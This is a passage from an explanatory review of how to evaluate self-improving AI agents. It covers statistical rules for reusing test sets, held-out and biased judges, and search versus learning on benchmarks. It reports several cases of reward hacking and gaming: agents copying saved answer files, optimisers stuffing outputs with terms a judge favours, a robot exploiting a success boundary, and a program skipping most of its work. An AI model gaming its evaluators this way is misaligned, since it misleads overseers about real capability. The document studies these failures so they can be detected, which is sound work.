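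These results are less reassuring for small agent benchmarks, because seven of the eight tasks had at least 5,000 validation items and the eighth had 5 million tokens of text. With 500 items, the formula's margin at the seventh improvement would be 15 points. A short description, too, protects a test only if the test is large. Thirty-two tokens are too few to hold the answers to 5,000 unrelated questions but more than enough for the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions.

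The guarantee from the first experiment is also indirect, because it covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. Both experiments assume that the language model had not memorised validation data during its own training. Bertran and colleagues consider such memorisation unlikely but could not rule it out.

### Limiting what the system can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, restrict the system instead of the feedback. They prove that a self-modifying system keeps the standard guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the data, if and only if the family of all models it could reach has finite *capacity*. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, a family with a capacity of 5,000 could fit any yes-or-no answers,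 right or wrong, to some set of 5,000 questions.

Their "Two-Gate" rule turns this into a test for each change. The new model must belong to a family with a capacity of at most $K$ and beat the old one on the validation set by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a margin of error that holds for every model in the family at once, roughly proportional to $\sqrt{(K+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted change then improves true accuracy by at least $\tau$, even if the loop reuses the validation set for many rounds. The developers must choose the family and the thresholds before they see any validation results. If they adjust either afterwards, they need new data or a reusable holdout.

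The argument about short descriptions works for any kind of system but requires tight control over feedback. The capacity condition allows detailed feedback, but it is hard to apply to an agent that rewrites its own code, because its developers would need a useful limit on the combined capacity of all the programs it might write. Limiting each program separately is not enough, since together they can have a much larger capacity. The guarantee also no longer holds if the agent can weaken the rule that checks its changes.

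### A guarantee for every accepted change

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the counting argument to decide which changes a loop should accept. Its rule, REUSE, gives the improver unlimited access to a separate set of development data. The only information the improver gets from the evaluation set is which proposal, if any, REUSE accepted in each round.

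REUSE applies McNemar's test to each proposal at a significance level much stricter than the usual 5%. If several proposals pass, it accepts the one with the largest measured gain.

To set that level, REUSE divides an overall error probability $\alpha$, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could have arisen. If $p$ of the first $t-1$ rounds led to an accepted change, and each round had $K$ proposals, the run could have followed $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ different histories. Each comparison in round $t$ gets the share

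$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The shares add up to at most $\alpha$, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on the kind of tasks the evaluation set was drawn from. This holds for any improver, as long as the evaluation set is a random sample that was not used in development and the improver receives only the decisions.

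The required evidence grows quickly. Suppose each round has eight proposals, and half of each share goes to the acceptance test and half to estimating total progress. In the first round, a proposal with no losses needs 11 wins. In round 100, after three accepted changes, it needs 53. If the evaluation set has 200 tasks and the two versions disagree on a tenth of them, at most 20 wins are possible, so no proposal could pass in round 100. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules, the required evidence must grow similarly to keep an adaptive improver from eventually getting a false improvement accepted.

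The researchers tested REUSE on one task, predicting the type of forest cover on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier. The researchers measured true gains on 50,000 separate items and counted an accepted change as false if it brought no gain on those items. The table compares five of the eight rules they tested, with 30 runs for each combination of rule and evaluation set size.

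| Rule | True gain in points, 2,000 items | Changes accepted per run, 2,000 items | False changes in 30 runs, 2,000 items | True gain in points, 10,000 items | False changes in 30 runs, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of up to eight, if better | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Elite (population search) | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 59 |
| McNemar's test at 5% per proposal | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
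| 5% divided evenly over the run | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 items, 20.7% of the changes Elite accepted were false, the highest share of any rule. REUSE accepted no false changes with either size of evaluation set. However, false changes did little damage in this experiment. Taking the best of up to eight proposals produced almost exactly the same true gains as REUSE, and with 2,000 items the final reported gain was only 0.43 points too high. Accepting only real improvements, as REUSE did, still matters if developers want to learn from individual changes or apply them elsewhere.

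REUSE's large lead at 2,000 items over the evenly divided budget is harder to explain. After the first accepted change, REUSE always requires stronger evidence than the even division does, so a more lenient threshold could have helped it only up to that point.

### Weaker guarantees and final scores

PACE, the betting rule from ZayxShawn, offers a weaker guarantee but is easier to satisfy. Each win multiplies the imaginary fund by 1.5 and each loss halves it, so eight wins in a row take it past the twentyfold mark. If a proposal is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair, and the fund has at most a one in twenty chance of ever growing twentyfold. This holds however often the program checks the fund, so the program can stop a comparison as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In runs with a planted improvement, PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better.

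The 5% limit applies to each proposal separately, so the guarantee allows an average of ten false acceptances over 200 useless proposals. It also assumes that the bets on a useless proposal are no better than fair, which may not be true if the improver wrote the proposal using earlier results on the same tasks. ZayxShawn has no proof for that case and relies on the experiments. The rule in the table that applies McNemar's test to each proposal is a simplified version of PACE. With 2,000 items, it accepted 4 false changes out of about 190.

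*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses what to report once a search is over. Its method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that the search did not use. It splits the pool randomly in half, gives more weight to candidates that score better on one half, and measures the weighted average score on the other. It does this for ten splits and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the weights. The interval's guarantee holds for large samples and a fixed shortlist. It also requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, so SIREN cannot give all the weight to the top candidate.

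Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The best candidate's score on the pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. But the reference was the expected score under SIREN's own weighting, which barely favoured the better candidates. For example, two candidates scoring 30% and 40% would receive weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. Some of the apparent bias is therefore the best candidate's real advantage over a typical one. A team that plans to use a single version can get a more direct answer by choosing it first and then scoring it once on unused items.

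### When to use fresh tasks

Reusing a test is reasonable when it is large compared with the information that has leaked from it. Suppose a 5,000-item test has been used fifty times, has returned only "better" or "not better" each time, and has returned "better" no more than seven times. It can still confirm a gain of ten points over the first version, but not a gain of two.

Many self-improving agents work under much less favourable conditions, with a few hundred tasks, gains of a few points, and an improver that reads records of failed attempts. One such record can reveal more about the test than all the accept-or-reject decisions in a run, so neither REUSE's guarantee nor the one for one-bit feedback applies if the records come from the evaluation set. It is safer to use three sets of tasks: one that the improver can read in full, one used only to decide which changes to accept, and one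 that the developers use once, to score the final version. If a disappointing score leads them to change the settings and run the loop again, they need a new third set.

When a program can easily generate new tasks, evaluators have little reason to reuse the final test. Limiting feedback from the test is more useful when each new task takes hours of expert work.

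## Why must the judge be held out as well as the tasks?

Fresh tasks remove the luck of choosing among noisy scores, but they do not correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the accountant in the expense example sometimes used last year's meal allowance, and a rewrite led the agent to do the same. If that accountant also marked the fresh claims, the gain would still appear real.

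### Two parts of a false gain

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, separate this kind of error from a failure to generalise. They study robots and self-driving vehicles, whose improvement loops often rely on a trained judge. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain that a loop reports, $\Delta^{\text{in}}$ the true gain on the loop's own tasks, and $\Delta$ the true gain on held-out tasks. Then

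$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\underbrace{(\hat\Delta-\Delta^{\text{in}})}_{\text{judge error}}+\underbrace{(\Delta^{\text{in}}-\Delta)}_{\text{transfer gap}}.$$

*Judge error* is the part of a measured gain that comes from mismeasuring performance on the loop's own tasks. The *transfer gap* is the part of a real gain on those tasks that does not carry over to new conditions.

To measure the two parts for the expense agent, the company could ask a second accountant, who uses the current allowance, to work through both sets of claims independently.

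| Claims | Answers from | Old instructions | New instructions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 original | First accountant | 60% | 78% | 18 |
| 50 original | Second accountant | 60% | 74% | 14 |
| 200 fresh | Second accountant | 60% | 69% | 9 |

The reported gain is 9 points too high. Four of those points are judge error, from two claims on which the new instructions reproduce the first accountant's mistake. The old instructions got both claims wrong by either accountant's figures. The other five points are the transfer gap, which includes memorised answers such as the one for claim 17. Luck can contribute to either part, since a random marking slip adds to judge error and instructions that happen to suit these 50 claims add to the transfer gap.

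The transfer gap and the judge's error can also be negative. If a judge scores the new version too low, its error can cancel a transfer gap of the same size, and the reported gain will be right by accident.

A more accurate judge reduces only the judge error. Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can detect the transfer gap if it uses only the two versions' behaviour on the loop's own tasks. The same results on the 50 claims are consistent with the new instructions doing 10 points better on next month's claims or 10 points worse. The rule has the same information in both cases, so it accepts the change with the same probability $p$. It is therefore wrong with probability $p$ if the new instructions do worse and $1-p$ if they do better, and these add up to one however accurate the marking is.

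This proof covers the worst case and does not show that a bad future is likely. If the loop's tasks are a random sample of the tasks the system will face, and the loop has not adapted to them, the system's results on those tasks are good evidence of how it will do on the rest. The proof matters most when new conditions differ from those in the loop or the loop has fitted its tasks closely.

### Experiments with robots and driving

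Huang and colleagues built SealedLoop, which adds a held-out judge to an existing loop. Before each round, SealedLoop fixes a set of test conditions that the improver cannot see. It then runs the old and new versions on the same conditions, one pair of runs at a time, and calculates a range of plausible values for the true gain. It keeps the new version if the whole range is above zero, and restores the old one if the whole range is below zero or the conditions run out. Like the betting rule in PACE, the test can stop at any point without raising its error rate, which is at most 5% per decision if the conditions are independent draws.

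In the first experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put groceries in a basket. After each round of attempts, a classifier used the final camera images to label some attempts as successes. The robot's control model, or *policy*, trained on those attempts, and the classifier trained on its own labels. The held-out judge was the simulator's exact record of success on new starting conditions of the same kind, so any consistent difference between the two judges was the classifier's error.

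In one generation, the classifier accepted 65 of the new policy's 196 failures. In these failures, the arm was still holding the object at the edge of the basket when the attempt ended, and the final image differed from a success by only a few pixels. The paper shows two of them, and a copy of the classifier from before the loop also gave both high scores. So the classifier had this weakness from the start, and the loop produced a policy whose failures exposed it. The classifier had a different problem after a round with no failures to learn from. Once retrained, it accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures.

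These errors did limited damage. In 45 decisions, the classifier's test kept one policy that was worse and rejected three that were better. The final policies chosen this way raised the success rate by 21 points on average, compared with 18 for those chosen by the held-out judge. On new starting positions, the gains were only 2 points with the classifier and 6 with the held-out judge. When the researchers based decisions on the exact success record instead, using the same number of attempts as the classifier's test, the results agreed with the held-out test in 44 of 45 generations, so an accurate judge inside the loop would have been enough here.

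In the driving experiment, the policy planned a path from camera images, and NAVSIM, a driving simulator, scored each plan from 0 to 1 according to rules on collisions, progress and staying on the road. The loop used recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and its own judge was a network trained to predict the NAVSIM score. The held-out judge used the exact NAVSIM score on 16,685 frames from Boston. None of the 45 new policies in the main runs passed the held-out test. The loop's own judge kept three policies, and all three did worse in Boston.

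Three further runs began with a published driving policy. By the exact score, the new versions gained 0.047 to 0.058 on the loop's evaluation frames and lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. An error-free judge that scored only the loop's frames would have kept 8 of the 15 new versions. The same policies lost 0.038 to 0.064 on unseen recordings from the three training cities, which accounts for about 70% of the drop, so the change of city was not the main cause. A test on those recordings would have rejected or left undecided all 60 policies from the main and further runs, so held-out tasks from familiar cities would have exposed the problem.

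A test that rejects everything would also avoid these mistakes, so the researchers checked whether SealedLoop could detect real gains. They collected 76 pairs of driving policies and measured the true difference in each pair on the whole pool of held-out frames. The test accepted 11 of the 12 real gains, none of the 59 losses and none of the 5 pairs with little difference. All 12 gains came from comparing separately trained policies, because the loops had produced none. A simpler test, fixed in advance at 50 recorded drives, accepted an average of 10.8 of the 12 gains and used less than half as much data.

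The researchers then built a driving loop that did improve, by giving a weak policy new examples of expert driving in each generation. Its score in Boston rose from 0.638 to 0.674 under the held-out judge and to 0.649 under the loop's trained judge, which rejected nearly all the real gains. It rose most, to 0.689, when the loop accepted changes based on the exact score on its own frames. In this loop the gains transferred, and the held-out test was too strict to accept the smaller ones.

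The researchers also tested two published versions of the driving model ReCogDrive in a full-sized electric van on a real road, one from before and one from after a training step that raised its NAVSIM score from 0.861 to 0.904. Each version drove a 144-metre route with a left curve six times, and the safety driver did not know which version was in control. The later version went further in all six pairs, by 10.4 metres on average, but the safety driver had to stop every drive partway round the curve. If the versions were equally good, the later one would have about a 1 in 64 chance of going further in all six pairs. SealedLoop's own test, which also has to bound the size of the gain, was inconclusive. The result is modest evidence that the simulator was right about the direction of change for one training step.

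### Fresh tasks with a biased judge

A test can use new tasks and a different judge and still repeat the loop's mistake, if the two judges have similar biases. Chen and colleagues call this a *coupled audit*. Let $b(s)$ be the amount by which the in-loop judge overrates system $s$ because of a consistent bias. Suppose the judge in the final test overrates the same system by $\lambda b(s)$, apart from errors that average zero. The expected error in the measured gain is then

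$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_{\text{final}})-b(s_0)\big],$$

where $s_0$ is the starting system. If $\lambda$ is 0, the final judge's errors are unrelated to the in-loop judge's bias. If it is 1, the final judge shares the bias fully.

The new expense instructions truly gained 9 points on fresh claims. Suppose the first accountant's mistake of using last year's allowance adds 4 points to the measured gain on claims of this kind. If that accountant also prepares the answers for the fresh claims, $\lambda$ is 1 and the measured gain is 13 points. A colleague who makes the same mistake half as often has a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and will report 11 points. Only someone with no tendency to make that mistake will report 9 on average. Using more claims would not reduce this error.

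The error in the measured gain depends on how much the judge's bias changes between versions. A judge that overrates the old and new versions equally still measures the gain correctly. But a loop tends to keep changes that the judge overrates, so the bias often grows. If each of ten accepted changes adds at least one point of bias and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the final test will overstate the gain by at least 5 points.

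*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how widely language models can share such a bias. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school maths questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Over three runs, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not inflate, so the inflation came from training against the judge.

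Zhou gave the answers from one run to other judges not used in the training. The original judge's acceptance of wrong answers had risen by 25 points. A Llama model's rose by 9 points, a Gemma model's by 15 and a larger Qwen model's by 25. Dividing each rise by the original judge's gives rough values for $\lambda$ of 0.35, 0.6 and nearly 1. When the original judge, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

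Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason first, it was right 84% of the time before training. That left fewer wrong answers that could be judged correct, and the gap between its judged and actual accuracy was only about 9 points.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one almost removed the bias. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to solve the problem and compare. This works if the judge can solve the tasks itself and a program can compare the two answers, so it would be much harder to apply to an essay.

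### How loops exploit learned judges

Researchers had measured the effect of optimising against a flawed judge before the current wave of self-improving agents. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a "gold" reward model to stand in for human raters and used its labels to train smaller "proxy" models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, which served as the in-loop judge, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the held-out gold model.

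The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. In one method, the language model writes several answers and the proxy picks the best. For this method, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, after which stronger selection makes the answers worse. The constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, they did not find a similar law for the amount of data used to train the proxy. The experiment also shows disagreement with another model, since no person rated the answers.

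Similar failures occur in loops that rewrite instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review and code assessment. In one case, an agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and a language model judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser found that the judge favoured certain terms and instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. The percentages are rough because Wahi's compliance test sets had at most 19 cases each and the results come from single runs.

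Rewriting a judge's instructions may not help much. Wahi tested this on a different judge, which rated the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5. Four rounds of clearer definitions, score limits and checking steps never raised its exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of only three repositories. Engineers had rated just 15 of the 54, and a model tuned to match them had rated the rest, so the experiment mostly measured agreement between models.

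In Wahi's cases, the fault was in what the judge rewarded. Lin (2026), in *Reels-RSI*, found a bias in the order of presentation. Lin's system writes code that produces short explainer videos, and an agent revises the instructions for making them. A language model compared frames from the old and new videos blind. The new instructions won 11 of 12 votes on the training topics and 8 of 12 on held-out topics, which met Lin's rule for accepting them.

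Each topic had three votes, and the new video came second in two of them. When Lin repeated the judging, the same model chose the second video 81% of the time, and two other models chose it 67% and 62%. A judge that always chose the second video would have produced the 8–4 result on the held-out topics. In the repeated votes where the new video came first, it won 8 of 12 on the training topics and 6 of 12 on the held-out ones, and neither result is distinguishable from chance.

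Lin changed the rule to compare how often each video wins when it comes first. The original revision would still have passed, but with ties on three of the eight topics. Correcting for order could not fix the changes in content: the new scripts had dropped thirteen facts across six topics and added six across five. Lin discovered the losses by reading the scripts, but the judge was given only still frames and a summary of the storyboard. The held-out topics had not exposed either problem, because the same judge marked them.

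### Should judges improve too?

Keeping one judge throughout also has disadvantages. Once every candidate does well on a test, the test can no longer guide the search. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore propose improving the judges alongside the agents they score.

Their system divides the search into periods, with one judge fixed during each. The search also produces new judges and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. At the end of a period, a new judge takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on that set is higher than the current judge's. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge, since scores from two judges are not comparable. The periods get longer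 during the run, which limits how often old agents must be scored again.

The fixed examples stop the standard from drifting, but they also limit it. In an article about the project, Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the examples tie the judges to what human grades or decisions can already measure. They want to keep the examples as a safeguard and add other goals. For instance, their paper reviewers had accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, until they treated both kinds about equally. That corrects one known bias, but equal strictness does not show that the reviewer recognises good papers.

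The results are most convincing where a test outside the loop can check them. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with executable tests, adding an improving code reviewer raised the pass rate on held-out tasks to 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation.

The results for the paper-writing agents are harder to interpret. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best agent's papers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-judge baseline. The system itself had developed one of those reviewers. The advantage remains without that reviewer, as the other three accepted an average of 43.7% of the agent's papers and 25.7% of the baseline's. But their individual acceptance rates for the agent's papers were 5%, 40% and 86%, so they disagree greatly about what counts as acceptable, and they may still share biases that favour the agent's papers. For proof writing, Chen and colleagues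 point out that the advantage depends on including the system's own grader. Without it, the agent scores 4.03 out of 7 and a hand-built system scores 4.08.

Chen and colleagues note that a fixed reference makes successive judges comparable, but not the papers or proofs those judges mark. Of the 90 studies in their review, 14 describe systems that change their own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed external reference.

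### Which judges are independent?

Executable checks, expert panels with measured agreement, and fixed sets of labelled examples can each fail in different ways, but Chen and colleagues suggest them as references whose errors may be unrelated to those of the loop's judge.

Good writing doesn't affect the result of an executable check, such as a test suite or a simulator, but the check measures only what its programmer specified. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted new skills for 123 rounds without ever succeeding at the target task. The loop counted an object as reached when the robot got to a spherical boundary around it, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. The agent must also have no access to the answers. In one of Wahi's test sets, agents found saved copies of the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47. In a clean environment without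 file access, the score was 68.1%. Wahi noticed because one case had a faulty reference answer that an agent would not have given without copying it, and he now plants such cases.

Experts can check qualities that a program cannot, but they are expensive and can prefer a convincing answer to a correct one. They should mark without knowing which version of the system produced the work, and some should mark the same items so that researchers can measure how closely they agree. Of the 25 studies in the review that covered open-ended tasks, only one relied on human raters alone for its final test. Four used a language model from another family as the judge, fifteen combined several kinds of judge, and five reported no test beyond the tasks used for development.

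Fixed labels are easy to reuse and do not change during the loop, but they can be wrong from the start. A fault in one of Wahi's data pipelines labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions because following them had lowered the score.

For open-ended work, a language model can still do most of the marking if experts check a random sample of outputs from both the original and the final system. The sample needs to include the final system's outputs because a self-improvement loop can change the kinds of errors the judge has to catch. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of incorrect answers before training and 91% afterwards.

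## Did the system learn, or did it only get more attempts?

Even with an accurate judge, a loop can solve more of its tasks simply because it tries them more often. Suppose the expense agent has a 30% chance of getting a difficult claim right, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-0.3)^k,$$

which is 83% for five attempts. If the company already has the accountant's answer, it can pick out the correct attempt and count the claim as solved. But the agent's chance on the next difficult claim is still 30%.

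Making many attempts at a task and keeping the best one is *search*. A system has *learned* if it retains something that helps with tasks it has not yet tried. Self-improvement loops mix the two, because each round of changes also adds more attempts. To separate them, researchers can test the final system on held-out tasks. They can also compare the loop with plain search at a *matched budget*, where both methods use the same amount of computation and receive the same feedback.

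### When search is enough

Sometimes we only need a correct solution, whether or not the system learned. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a Google DeepMind coding agent of the same name that uses language models to write programs, runs and scores them automatically, and gives the better ones back to the models to change further. The agent found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can check with algebra that the new method works for every pair of matrices, however many failed programs came first and whether or not AlphaEvolve is now better at other problems. This check has no noise, so the result isn't subject to the winner's curse either.

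Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and used it in two ways. In "search mode", each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. Only the object matters, and the programs that found it may be useless for anything else. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write a program that solves the problem for every size $n$, and the program is scored on a range of sizes. A program could do well on all of those sizes and fail on the next, so the score alone can't show whether AlphaEvolve has found a general solution. For one problem, about Kakeya sets in finite fields, two other AI systems showed that it had, by proving that its construction was correct and putting the proof in a form that a computer could check.

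Many of AlphaEvolve's practical results also have to work in new cases. Its rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres must handle jobs that did not exist when AlphaEvolve found it. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is better evidence of generalisation than a score on the jobs used in the search. In its second *AlphaEvolve* post (2026), Google DeepMind also reported a change to the Spanner database that cut unnecessary writing to storage by 20%. How much that change saves will depend on what people store in the database.

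### What does a matched budget count?

When only the answer matters, comparing methods on a matched budget still shows whether a complicated search is worth using. Researchers often compare evolutionary systems like AlphaEvolve with independent sampling, in which a model writes each program from the task description alone, and they usually allow both methods the same number of programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 evolutionary runs and found that this gives evolutionary search a larger budget. An evolved program used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the model also had to read the current program and some earlier ones.

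Comparing at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs reduced evolution's average advantage only from 9% to 7% over 15 combinations of method and task. Sampling had almost stopped improving by that point, so the extra samples added little. In 12 of the combinations, evolution was ahead by 5% or less, or slightly behind. In the other three, all on one geometry problem where repeated editing kept improving the results, it led by 23 to 28%. These figures probably understate what evolution can do, because its scores were still rising when the comparison ended.

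A faulty scorer had distorted the results much more. On a task about scheduling database transactions, one evolved program scored five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule all of them, the advantage of the method that produced this program fell to 2% with token use held equal.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, matched budgets in dollars instead, spending $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of them. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the model a random choice of earlier working programs, equalled or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.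 The prompt also mattered, so a comparison that gives one method better hints is unfair even if the spending is equal. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them.

### Five attempts at Terminal-Bench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to agents that rewrite their own harnesses. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, such as building a program or recovering a damaged database, that an agent completes by typing commands. Each method could make five attempts per task. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini over two runs.

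| Method | What changes between attempts | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | Nothing | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | The agent reads a summary of its last attempt | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | One harness, shared by all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | A separate harness for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

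Without tests, the agents had to judge their own work. Parallel sampling, in which the model chose among its five attempts, gave the best average score. Harness scaling came close, and only these two methods helped all three models. Harness evolution did slightly worse on average than a single attempt with the original harness and lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3 to 69.7.

With tests, every method had access to the pass or fail result of each attempt. Parallel sampling scored 82.0 and harness evolution 69.7, but the two figures measure different things. Parallel sampling used the tests to pick a successful attempt out of five, so a task counted as solved if any attempt passed. Harness evolution's figure is the success rate of single attempts. If both are scored on any success in five, parallel sampling's lead shrinks from 12.3 points to 3. Harness evolution's single-attempt score was only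 2.1 points above the original harness's, even on the tasks used to optimise it.

The harness methods even used slightly more computation, because Wang and colleagues did not count the computation spent writing the edits. Doubling the number of attempts to ten with Claude Opus 4.6 gave no method a clear lead over sequential refinement. Harness scaling solved 94.4% of tasks at least once and sequential refinement solved 93.1%, a difference within the variation between runs.

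These comparisons cannot show whether a revised harness would help with new tasks. Parallel sampling produces nothing that can be reused on new tasks, so a harness that helped with them would be valuable even if it scored lower than parallel sampling on the original 89. To test whether a harness would carry over, the researchers evolved one on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 63.3 to 64.5, GPT-5.4's stayed at 72.1, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 54.4 to 53.0. The average was 63.2 before and after.

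Many of the edits recorded fixes for particular tasks. In harness scaling, for instance, one edit named the exact version of a program to install, and another copied facts about a dataset into the prompt. Harness evolution also produced broader advice, such as copying fragile files before changing them. But a capable agent can often work such things out during a single attempt, so having them in the prompt saves time but doesn't help the agent solve many more tasks.

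The held-out result is good evidence against a large gain but not a small one, because each of the 34 test tasks is worth almost 3 points. Choosing a version by its score on 10 tasks is also unreliable. That score has a standard error of about 15 points, so a better harness could easily have scored below a worse one. The researchers tested one evolution method, AHE, and switched off its search for ready-made harnesses elsewhere.

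### Where a better harness did help

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve. A basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models themselves. The researchers therefore tried games with unfamiliar rules, frequent feedback and much more room for improvement.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. Sequential refinement and harness scaling both began with the same harness and could take up to 2,000 actions per game. Over 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with sequential refinement and 77.5 with harness scaling, which did better in 19 games and worse in 4. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1 and 38.2. When the agents could keep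 notes but not write tools or other parts of the harness, Opus averaged 59.3 and Terra 25.9.

One game required matching symbols that might be rotated or reflected. GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols, and with notes alone it was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that read the pixels directly and compared the symbols in every orientation. It finished the game in 256 actions.

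The second test used five games from EdgeBench, in which the agent writes a program that plays the game. Each method had 12 hours, including any time spent editing the harness. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, and was ahead in 7 of the 10 combinations of game and model. The gain may be smaller than on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the 12-hour limit is stricter. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, not thinking or tool use, and the agents with full harness scaling ran their tools 130 to 200 times per game there.

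These agents learned something within each game, since they used each tool about ten times on average. But they revised a separate harness for every game, and the researchers did not test whether a harness from one game would help in another. The wins are therefore consistent with the flat result on the 34 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, where a single harness had to work for every task.

But a shared harness can carry over to new tasks. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models revise a harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The revising models could study 160 tasks, and the final test used 448 others from the same five benchmarks, covering web search, office work and general agent tasks. On these held-out tasks, the original harness scored 29.7. The best revision, by GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by a combination of human-written harnesses.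 Extra attempts cannot explain this gain, because the revising models had never seen the test tasks and each harness got the same number of attempts at them.

Much of the gain came from fixing an obvious omission. The original harness could run commands and submit an answer, but it had no tools for searching the web. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some, and its score on search tasks rose by 32.8 points, which accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained overall. Office tasks improved by only 3.2 points. The Terminal-Bench agents had also started with little more than a command line, but their tasks rarely needed anything else. This difference in what the tasks required probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

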